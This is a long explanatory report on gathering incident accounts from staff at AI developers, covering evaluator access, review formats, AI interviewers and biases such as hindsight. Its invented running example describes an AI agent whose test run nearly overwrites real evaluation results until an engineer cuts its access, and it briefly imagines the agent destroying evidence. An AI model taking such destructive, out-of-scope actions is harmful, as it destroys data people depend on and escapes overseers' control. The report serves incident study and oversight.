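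METR acknowledges that the companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" without any notice in the text. To protect its working relationships, METR was fairly selective about which redactions it contested and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader who commented on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

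METR stands by its conclusions, and a broad judgement about risk may well still hold after some descriptive detail is removed. But a collection of incident accounts consists mostly of such detail and would be ruined without it. Ruth's early write lock is the sort of detail that a company could remove without changing anyone's overall conclusion. Companies' right to leave silently causes a different problem, since readers of such a report can't tell whether a company with worse incidents dropped out.

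Several people may draft a company's answer and a lawyer may check it, which should reduce mistakes but can hide a disagreement between two teams. METR has since asked for more direct access to people. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed method for investigating incidents, which includes interviewing employees and examining transcripts and training conditions. In October 2026 METR also proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

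Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams that month. It gave up any veto over METR's findings and kept only narrowly defined rights to redact. METR can publicly question the redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. This encouragement helps, but it is not a written promise that staff won't suffer for what they say.

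METR's separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published in November, had looser terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

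That assessment also drew on informal polls on the messaging service Slack. From the polls and interviews, METR found that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A poll takes a minute to answer and reaches people who would never agree to an interview. But the answers are estimates, because nobody observed the same weeks of work without AI. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had cited research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

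For incidents, it's better to poll people about things they did, such as "How many times in the past month did you stop an agent by hand?" The collector can then use the answers to decide whom to interview. In an invented example, 400 people receive the poll, 240 reply and 60 say they stopped at least one agent. The collector draws 15 of the 60 at random for interviews. People who were busy stopping agents may not have had time to reply, so it's worth following up with a few of the 160 who didn't.

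### How to run a post-incident review

A post-incident review is a meeting or document in which those involved reconstruct an incident soon after it. Software engineers usually call it a postmortem. Etsy, the online marketplace, published a *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* in 2016, by John Allspaw, Morgan Evans and Daniel Schauenberg, which is mainly about running the meeting. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, from the same year, has a chapter on postmortems that is mainly about the document. The two fit together well:

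1. **Decide whether to hold a review.** Google recommends setting the triggers beforehand. Its examples include lost data, a failure of monitoring and an on-call engineer having to intervene. Stopping an agent by hand could meet the last of these even if the agent did no damage.
2. **Choose a facilitator** who had no part in the incident.
3. **Draft a timeline** from logs, charts and chat messages.
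4. **Open the meeting** by explaining that its purpose is to learn what happened, not to find who was at fault.
5. **Go through the timeline** and ask people what they saw, expected and did. The facilitator steps in when somebody starts telling a colleague what she should have done.
6. **Leave the fixes until last**, or hold a second meeting for them.
7. **Write it up.** Google's sample document covers the impact, trigger, root causes, detection, timeline and action items. Senior engineers review the draft before the team shares it more widely.

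Google's sample also has a "Where we got lucky" heading, which is worth copying onto any incident form because people who would never report a near miss may still have something to write under it.

A group review can reveal things that no single interview would. If Ruth mentions that she switched off the nightly copying, someone from the evaluation team may reply that they had been relying on it. Neither would have known before the review that the other's assumption was wrong.

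Differences in rank discourage people from speaking openly in group reviews. Once a director has said that the agent had too many permissions, a new engineer is unlikely to add that he couldn't read the dashboard. Ruth told an interviewer that she had switched off the copying, under a written promise of protection. She might not have admitted it in front of eight colleagues and the person who decides her bonus.

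Discussion also changes what people remember. In a 2003 experiment on eyewitnesses, Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people films of the same event from different angles, so that each person saw details the other could not. Although no manager was present and the partners had no reason to agree, 71% of those who discussed the film later reported at least one detail they could only have got from the discussion.

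This effect is especially harmful when the aim is to find tacit knowledge. Ruth recognised the early write as a warning, but Tom, the new colleague she mentioned, probably wouldn't have. After Ruth explains it to the meeting, everyone understands, and the write-up may record that "the team recognised the early write as a warning". The developer then misses the most important finding, that recognising the warning depended on who was on call.

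Looking for a single root cause also removes detail. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that disasters in complex systems need several failures at once, so naming a single root cause is a mistake. The evaluation results were lost only because the test pointed at the real folder, the copying was off and nobody was watching. Reviewers who have to name one cause will leave out the other two, along with the accounts of the people who knew about them. Naming a cause does make it easier to assign someone to fix it, and Google's sample allows for more than one.

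Individual accounts should therefore come first. Before anyone sees the draft timeline, each person spends ten minutes alone writing down what they saw, expected and did, and sends it to the facilitator. The facilitator keeps these notes unedited and where the writers' managers can't see them. In the meeting, junior people speak first, and anyone who assesses their performance stays away if possible. The write-up should include disagreements without resolving them. If a collector arrives only after the meeting, interviews are still worthwhile, but the collector should label the accounts as no longer independent of each other.

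### Diaries and field notes

A diary can cut the delay between an event and its account from weeks to hours. Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) used one in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* to study an experienced engineer who spent 12 weeks building software with AI coding agents. The software makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. The engineer wrote 88 field notes, about one a day.

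Davis and colleagues treated each note as a critical incident, meaning anything the engineer found notable enough to record, so the 88 notes include decisions and good ideas as well as failures. For each, they wrote a memo on what had triggered it, how he had interpreted it, what he did and what followed. They also traced the notes to the project's record of 18,662 code changes.

The notes help to explain the changes. For example, the engineer at first had agents check whether other agents' work respected the structure of the software. As the code grew, a full check no longer fitted into the amount of text an agent could handle. The checks were expensive and inconsistent, and the structure began to deteriorate. Part by part, he replaced the agents' checks with automatic tests that give the same result every time. The code history records the new tests, but it alone would not show what had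 gone wrong before. Of the 88 notes, 55 were mainly about adding a check or redesigning the software.

Seven notes were about his own feelings. Davis and colleagues also disclose that he used the tools obsessively, which harmed his health and personal relationships. A standard incident form has no field for that, although the state of the person supervising the agents may well affect which problems they notice.

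The engineer also co-wrote the paper and led the sorting of the notes. This gave the team an unusual advantage, because his co-authors could ask him about remarks such as "ask me how I know", which appears in one note. He also helped to build the theory that explained his own experiences. During the study he gave four talks about the project, partly to force himself to put his intuitions into words. The audiences were uncritical, and retelling the story may have made it tidier than the events were.

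Davis and colleagues acknowledge the risks of selective memory and confirmation bias. A second author sorted ten of the notes separately and mostly agreed with the professor who kept the diary, but that can't reveal what the professor never wrote down. He inspected almost none of the code the agents produced, so the diary would have missed any fault that set off no check and annoyed no user. The paper also accepts that one professor working alone can't represent teams at a large developer.

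The collector could ask on-call engineers to write three lines at the end of each shift for two weeks, on what surprised them, what they stopped and what nearly happened. This is more realistic than asking for a daily note for 12 weeks, which few would write. The collector can then interview them about the most puzzling entries. Before they start, the engineers need to know who can read the notes, because a diary of near misses would interest their employer and possibly a court.

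### Interviews conducted by an AI

An AI interviewer may be able to ask follow-up questions, as a human interviewer would, at close to the cost of a questionnaire. Anthropic introduced one, Anthropic Interviewer, in December 2025. Its Claude model drafts an interview plan for researchers to review, conducts the interviews by text chat and helps analyse them. In the first study, it interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work, for 10 to 15 minutes each, which would have taken a human interviewer about 260 hours.

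The participants liked the interview, and about 97% felt that it had captured their thoughts well. That is encouraging, but people can be satisfied with a shallow interview. Their accounts also differed from Anthropic's usage data. They described 65% of their AI use as working together with the AI and 35% as handing tasks over, whereas the two were about equal in conversations with Claude. The people and tools differed between the two sources, so this doesn't prove that the participants were wrong.

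Randomly assigning people to a human or an AI interviewer is a better test of depth. Alexander Wuttke and colleagues (2024) did this with a small group of university students in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, using the same questions about politics for both. They concluded that the AI produced data of comparable quality. However, political opinions are easier to collect than incident accounts, because the students didn't have to reconstruct a sequence of events or risk their jobs. Text chat also hides hesitation, since a pause looks the same as someone stepping away from the screen. Ruth paused before she admitted switching off the copying, and a human interviewer would know to wait.

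People may tell a machine more than they would tell a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing personal information than those who believed a person did, probably because they felt nobody was judging them. Staff at an AI developer know that the system stores their words and that somebody may read them, so this advantage could easily disappear.

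The most serious danger for incident accounts is a follow-up question that contains an invented fact. Suppose Ruth types that the lock appeared early, and the model replies, "So the alert warned you about the lock. What did it say?" There was no alert, but a tired engineer might go along with it. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and asked some of them misleading questions. A chatbot produced 1.7 times as many false memories as a written survey. The researchers had set it up to agree with people's answers, so a careful design should do better. A collector can instruct the model to build each follow-up from the speaker's own words, then read a sample of transcripts and count the questions that introduced a new fact.

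Transcripts of AI interviews also need the same protection as other interview transcripts. Anthropic published the 1,250 transcripts from its first study. In January 2026 the computer scientist Tianshi Li reported that she had used widely available AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular published works, and so to their authors.

A developer has a conflict of interest when its own model interviews its staff. The employer controls the model's instructions and probably the transcripts, so an engineer has little reason to believe a promise of confidentiality in the chat. The model may also be the one that failed, or a closely related one. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, it may not ask about it and may then leave it out of the analysis. Using the in-house model is reasonable for sorting routine reports that staff have already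 agreed to share with their employer. For sensitive accounts, an outside collector should run a different developer's model on computers that the employer can't access, or send a human interviewer.

### Choosing a format

Most collectors will need more than one format. A short form can stay open all year, and a quarterly poll can find people with incidents that nobody reported on the form. Collectors can then keep long interviews for the few events in which someone's judgement made a difference. The times in the table are rough estimates per person giving an account and exclude preparation and analysis.

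| Format | Time per person | Use it when | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one interview | 90 minutes | Someone's judgement changed the outcome, or the subject is sensitive | Breadth |
| Written report | 15 minutes | Incidents are frequent and details fade quickly | Follow-up questions, and whatever the form omits |
| Questionnaire or poll of staff | 1 to 20 minutes | You need to find the right people or compare teams | The sequence of events |
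| Questionnaire to a company | Days, shared among several staff | You need the official account of how systems work | Disagreement between staff, and details that the company redacts |
| Post-incident review | 60 to 90 minutes | Several teams each know part of the story | Minority views and embarrassing facts, unless individual accounts come first |
| Diary or field notes | 5 minutes a shift | Small surprises matter and people would soon forget them | Anything the writer didn't notice, and people who stop writing |
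| AI interviewer | 10 to 30 minutes | You need simple accounts from hundreds of people | Hesitations, trust, and accuracy if the model invents details |

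## How knowing the outcome and the passing of time change an account

Whatever the format, people usually describe an incident hours or months later, when they already know how it ended. If Ruth, the invented on-call engineer, says the early write lock was an obvious warning, that may be hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. If she says she handled the night well because nothing was lost, that may be outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. She might also put two steps in the wrong order because she has forgotten what happened and filled the gap with something plausible, which people do even when they don't know the outcome.

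Forgetting and hindsight bias need different remedies. A note written the same night protects against forgetting, but it protects much less against hindsight bias if Ruth read the agent's transcript before writing it.

### Hindsight bias

Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiment in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that paper, describes how he gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the war had ended, and three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the passage. These are the averages for one set of students, with 20 in each group:

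| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and with passages about a near-riot and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only 2.1% gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%.

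The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and students who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. This shift may damage an incident account more than the change in probabilities does, because speakers choose which facts to mention and may leave out those that now seem irrelevant.

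Asking people to disregard the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, the average difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who hadn't been told the outcome, the average difference was 8.7 points.

Unlike these students, an engineer had her own expectations before she learned the outcome. Fischhoff and a colleague tested that situation too. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving events they believed had happened higher probabilities than they really had, and events that hadn't happened lower ones.

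Hindsight bias is moderate on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an effect size of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, which is an effect of roughly the same size. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real events or case histories, and incident accounts resemble the case histories.

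Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an estimated effect of 0.12. The wider literature is large enough that the bias is very likely real, but a particular engineer's account may not contain it.

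Hindsight bias can distort people's memory of what they expected even when the outcome seems less foreseeable in retrospect. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them than before, but their memory of what they had expected still moved 7.2 points towards what happened. An engineer who insists that nobody could have seen a failure coming may therefore be wrong about what she expected.

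### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether a result changes people's opinion of a decision even when they know exactly how risky it was. They gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

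Across all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 on the scale. Hindsight bias can't easily explain the gap, because the students knew the risk was 8% in both versions. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, but those seven also gave higher ratings when the outcome was good.

Twenty students is a very small sample, and because each rated both versions, many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) fixed both problems in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and was 0.64 among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

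Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the proportion of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The anaesthetists were not given probabilities, so a permanent injury may also have made the danger seem more foreseeable. The ratings therefore probably reflect both outcome bias and hindsight bias, as they would in most reviews of real incidents.

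*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a recent experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored written cases out of 10, where 5 or less meant insufficient. They gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 if the patient did well and 5.25 if the patient did badly. About 88% of their negative comments were specific, compared with 44% of their positive ones. If engineers are similar, a team will explain a failure in detail but give a near miss only general praise, such as "good catch".

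By luck, nothing was lost after Ruth switched off the nightly copying, so her colleagues may regard her decision as ordinary housekeeping. If she had looked at the dashboard five minutes later, the results would have been gone, and they might well have called the decision reckless, although she would have made it with the same information.

### Forgetting and filling in the gaps

In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus measured forgetting by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and later timing how long it took to relearn them. Relearning took 58% less time than the original learning after 20 minutes, 34% less after a day and 21% less after a month. He was his only subject, and an engineer will remember a frightening night far better than a list of syllables. His results are still useful because they show that most of the loss comes early, so writing something down before going to bed probably matters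 more than whether the interview takes place in the third week or the fourth.

People also add details that were never there. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with the word "hit", and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed.

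The wording of a later question changed what some students remembered about an accident, even though nobody had told them how it ended or given them a reason to distort their accounts. At an AI developer, the influential wording might come from an incident title, such as "eval data loss (averted)", which everyone who joins the discussion reads before describing what they saw.

### What happens to an engineer's story

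Suppose Ruth had written a note on the night of the incident, before she read the agent's transcript, and told the story again six months later. Both versions below are invented.

| Her note that night | Her story six months later | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Write lock six minutes in. Odd. Maybe a test run?" | "The lock meant it was about to wipe the results." | A puzzling sign has become an obvious warning |
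| "Could message the owner, or wait and see what it writes." | "I had to cut it off." | The alternatives have vanished |
| "Opened the wrong job first, went back, then cut access." | "I saw the lock and cut access." | The sequence has become tidy |
| "Only saw it because I was bored and looked at the dashboard." | "On-call picked it up in three minutes." | Luck has become proof that the safeguards worked |

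The later version is shorter and more coherent, and Ruth would probably tell it with more confidence, so a collector who heard only that version would have little reason to doubt it. Her account could change in this way without her lying, though a wish to look competent would change it in the same way.

Each change also removes from the account a problem the developer could have fixed. If the lock was puzzling, on-call staff need to know what an early lock means. If Ruth opened the wrong job first, the dashboard may make two jobs easy to confuse, and the next engineer who confuses them may not have a minute to correct the mistake.

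### Near misses that look like successes

The effect in the last row of the table matters most for safety because it can make people less careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures because people count near misses as successes. In their first study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed.

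Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether a near miss changes what people do next. Participants managed a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather or wait. Everyone saw the same data on how often such weather caused failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive and felt the danger was smaller.

People's response to a near miss depends a lot on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used situations such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risk after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, describes these in *Interpreting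 Near Misses* as two ways of seeing the same event. People can see it as a "resilient" near miss, in which good work prevented the accident, or as a "vulnerable" one, in which luck did. AIHA says most people find near misses reassuring.

Sometimes they are right to be reassured. In an invented example, a team thinks it equally likely that its on-call checks catch 90% of misdirected runs or only 30%. If a routine check then catches one, the chance that the checks are the reliable kind rises to:

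0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

But Ruth caught hers because she was bored and glanced at the dashboard. If she was just as likely to do that with poor checks as with good ones, her catch is no evidence about the checks, and the chance that the checks are good stays at 50%. The team has also learned that a test run can point at the real folder when no second copy exists, which should make it more worried than before.

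An interviewer can distinguish luck from safeguards by asking, "If you hadn't looked at the dashboard, who would have noticed, and when?" If Ruth can name an alert or a colleague who would have stepped in, the safeguards deserve some credit. If she can't, the collector should record that luck prevented the incident.

### What reduces the distortion

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, and he is only cautiously hopeful about helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. A collector can therefore expect only modest gains from any technique that begins after the speaker knows the outcome.

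Collecting accounts early has the best support. Fiona Gabbert, Lorraine Hope and Ronald Fisher tested a written form that witnesses complete by themselves soon after an event. In their 2009 study, people who had filled it in recalled more correct details a week later than people who had not made an early record. Writing before the outcome is clear helps even more. The researchers in the Nixon study could detect the shift in people's memories only because they had the original predictions on file. On-call engineers could create the same kind of record by typing one line about what they think is happening and how sure they are whenever they start to look into something odd. An entry such as "Probably a test run, 70%" takes ten seconds to write and stays the same after the outcome is known.

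Reconstructing the timeline before discussing causes is sensible, though the evidence for it is indirect. The students in Fischhoff's research changed how much weight they gave the facts to fit the outcome, and a speaker who has already named a cause has a similar reason to leave out facts that don't fit it. If she lists the events first, those facts are at least recorded. Nobody seems to have tested whether this order of questions produces more accurate accounts of incidents.

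Researchers have tested more directly whether asking what else seemed possible reduces hindsight bias. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that the bias shrank when people had to explain how an experiment could have turned out differently. Hal Arkes and colleagues found in 1988 that neuropsychologists were less biased if they first wrote down a reason for each possible diagnosis. But when Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people in 2002 to think of either two or ten ways the war with the Gurkhas could have ended differently, those who had to find ten showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they struggled and took the difficulty as a sign that no other ending had been likely. An interviewer should therefore ask for only one or two alternatives ("What else could the lock have meant?").

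To judge a decision, it's better to find people who don't know the outcome than to ask people who do to ignore it. A commentary on PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, advises hospitals not to reveal outcomes to people who classify diagnostic mistakes. The collector could do the same by ending Ruth's log at 11:12, just before she acted, and showing it to five engineers who have never heard of the incident. If four of them would have let the agent run, the claim that "anyone would have stopped it" is wrong. The shortened log also helps Ruth remember what was on her screen, though she will still know what she read at 11:30.

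The interviewer also knows how the incident ended. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, a paper on healthcare training exercises, warns that people who lead debriefings may oversimplify the causes, and that running the same scenario repeatedly makes the problem worse. When two people conduct an interview, one of them could avoid reading the incident report beforehand, and would then ask about things the other considers settled.

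### The cognitive interview

Psychologists have studied one way of improving recall more thoroughly than the others. In the 1980s, Edward Geiselman, Ronald Fisher and colleagues developed the cognitive interview for police officers who question witnesses. It originally had four parts:

- The witness mentally returns to the scene, including what she could see and hear and how she felt.
- She reports everything, even details that seem trivial or incomplete.
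- She goes through the events in a different order, for example backwards from the end.
- She describes the scene as someone else there would have seen it.

Ruth might return to the scene by recalling where she was sitting, which windows were open and what she had planned to do next. Telling the story backwards, from cutting the agent's access to starting her shift, makes it harder to rely on a neat plot, and she may remember that she opened the wrong job first. Many interviewers leave out the change of viewpoint because it invites guessing. Leaving it out is wise here too, since Ruth can't know what Tom would have seen.

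*The Cognitive Interview* (2010), by Amina Memon, Christian Meissner and Joanne Fraser, combined 25 years of experiments that compared the cognitive interview with other interviews. The cognitive interview increased the number of correct details by 1.20 standard deviations, a very large effect, and the number of errors by 0.24. In a 1999 analysis by Günter Köhnken and colleagues, details from cognitive interviews were about as accurate as those from standard ones, with about 85% correct compared with 82%.

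The extra errors may still matter. In an invented example, a standard interview yields 40 correct details and 8 wrong ones, while a cognitive interview yields 55 correct and 10 wrong. The cognitive interview is slightly more accurate (85% against 83%), but it leaves the collector with two more false details, and she can't tell which details are false. It is a good choice if she wants leads that someone will check, but a poor one if a single detail, such as whether an alert went off, will decide who was at fault.

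In most of the experiments, witnesses watched a film or a staged event and took no part in it. The technique is also meant to improve memory for what happened, and there is little reason to think it removes hindsight bias. Ruth may recall the colour of the dashboard row perfectly and still be convinced that she knew at the time what the lock meant.

### When a log supplies the memory

An engineer who has forgotten a step often remembers it, along with what she was thinking, as soon as she sees its timestamp in the run log. But she may also read about a step she never noticed and come to believe that she noticed it at the time.

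Even a genuine record can have this effect. In *True Photographs and False Memories* (2004), Stephen Lindsay and colleagues asked 45 students to try to remember three events from their schooldays, one of which the researchers had made up. Half the students also received a real class photograph from the relevant year. About two thirds of this group reported some memory of the false event, compared with about a quarter of the others. The photograph gave students real faces and a real classroom to use in imagining the event. The researchers had also encouraged the students to believe that the event took place, as an interviewer with a theory might.

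Fuller records may also strengthen hindsight bias. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight* found outcome and hindsight bias in judgements of emergency care. It suggests, but didn't test, that doctors with more information might search it for signs that confirm a bad outcome, such as an unusual heart tracing. The same could easily happen with a 10,000-line log, where someone who knows the outcome can nearly always find a line that seems to predict it.

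Withholding the log altogether would waste a good source of detail. It's better to record how each detail entered the account, using a label for whether the speaker:

- mentioned it before seeing any records;
- remembered it when she saw the log; or
- learned it from the log.

In Ruth's account, the collector would label the lock as something she mentioned unprompted. The agent's start at 11:04 might be something she remembered on seeing the log, and its plan to overwrite the results is something she learned from the transcript. The labels also help prevent anyone who later compares the account with the log from treating a detail that came from the log as confirmation of it. If the speaker is unsure which label is right, the collector should choose the more cautious one.

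### What hindsight is good for

Some people would object that trying to remove hindsight is misguided, because looking back is how people learn what mattered. Before the incident, the early write lock was one of dozens of things on Ruth's screen, and only the outcome showed that it deserved attention.

The objection is partly right, as the researchers who discovered these biases acknowledge. Fischhoff points out that someone who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars should raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after seeing them win the fifth war. Baron and Hershey add that a bad outcome is a reasonable ground for suspicion when nobody knows what information the decision-maker had. Learning and hindsight bias can also occur together. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to replicate an experiment in which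 people who learned the true values of some items misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they were, but also made better estimates for new items.

The developer can therefore legitimately use hindsight to decide what to watch, change or test from now on. Hindsight doesn't justify conclusions about what Ruth could have known at 11:12 or whether she decided well, because those depend on the information she had then. One outcome also can't show how reliable a warning is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 jobs took an early write lock last year and four of them went on to threaten real data. If those were the only four threats all year, an investigator looking back would find that an early lock preceded every threat. But an engineer who saw an early lock would have had only a 2% chance of facing a real threat. An automatic pause might still be worthwhile at that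 rate if each false alarm delays work by a few minutes, but an engineer who let such a job run would not have been careless.

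## How staff present themselves and misjudge their own work

Hindsight and forgetting can distort an account even when the speaker has nothing to gain, but speakers often have a motive to shape it as well. Self-presentation means shaping an account to make the speaker, her team or her employer look a certain way, for example by leaving out an embarrassing fact or making a dull evening sound dangerous. People can also sincerely misjudge their own work. Promising them confidentiality won't correct that, because they aren't holding anything back.

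### Five versions of the same night

Ruth, the invented on-call engineer, had turned off the nightly copying herself and noticed the agent only because she was bored. Suppose also that the colleague who started the agent had mistakenly pointed its test run at the real folder. Each version below changes one part of this story.

| Distortion | What Ruth says | What the developer gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
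| Deliberate omission | "There was only one copy of the results." | It never turns the copying back on |
| Self-serving explanation | "I had no choice about the copying. Nobody would give us more storage." | It buys storage, but engineers can still switch off copying without telling anyone |
| Loyalty | "The agent somehow ended up in the real folder." | It looks for a fault in the agent, when the fault was in how people set up tests |
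| Exaggeration | "It was trying to destroy the evidence, and I had seconds to stop it." | It investigates sabotage |
| Sincere misjudgement | "I check the dashboard every few minutes, so I'd have caught it anyway." | It relies on a check that rarely happens |

The omission is hard to catch because the sentence is true. An employer's written promise not to punish honest mistakes should help prevent this, but if it protects only Ruth, she may still, out of loyalty, cover for the colleague who set up the test. The promise should therefore extend to everyone an account mentions. Exaggeration depends partly on the interviewer, since one who looks up sharply at the word "sabotage" is likely to hear more about it.

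Staff who criticize their employer can have motives to distort their accounts, as can those who defend it. Someone who resigned over safety has given up a good salary, and every alarming incident makes that decision look wiser. Former staff may also own shares, which gives them a reason to play incidents down, especially at a company about to go public, as Anthropic was in November 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites *Pacing the Frontier*, an open statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. A signatory who describes a near miss has a public position to stay consistent with, and so may a colleague who made a point of not signing.

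Outside evaluators also have interests. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for work that includes investigating AI incidents. Donors presumably give more when incidents look worrying, though METR also depends on the companies for access. Later that month, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own and wrote that it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. Outsiders have to take that statement on trust, as they would if it came from an AI developer. Such motives are a reason to check an account, but the account may still be true.

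### Developers who felt faster than they were

The clearest measurement of sincere misjudgement in AI work comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own to-do lists, broken into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers recorded their screens while they worked and afterwards reported how long each task had taken. If they had been allowed AI, they also estimated how much time it had saved.

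Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results, which cover 246 tasks. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, so the developers were less wrong than the experts.

The developers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the tools helped. They knew how long each task had taken because they had just reported it, but they misjudged how long the same task would have taken without AI, which none of them had observed.

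The slowdown result is out of date. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. METR's later experiment, in which developers held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, pointed to a speed-up instead. The gap between what people felt and what METR measured, about 40 percentage points, may have changed too. As of its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR knew of no other study that had compared survey answers with an experiment on the same people.

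### What people say AI adds to their work

METR ran that survey between February and April 2026 and received usable answers from 349 people, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

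The two measures differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Counting the rest of the week at normal speed, the apparent speed-up is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

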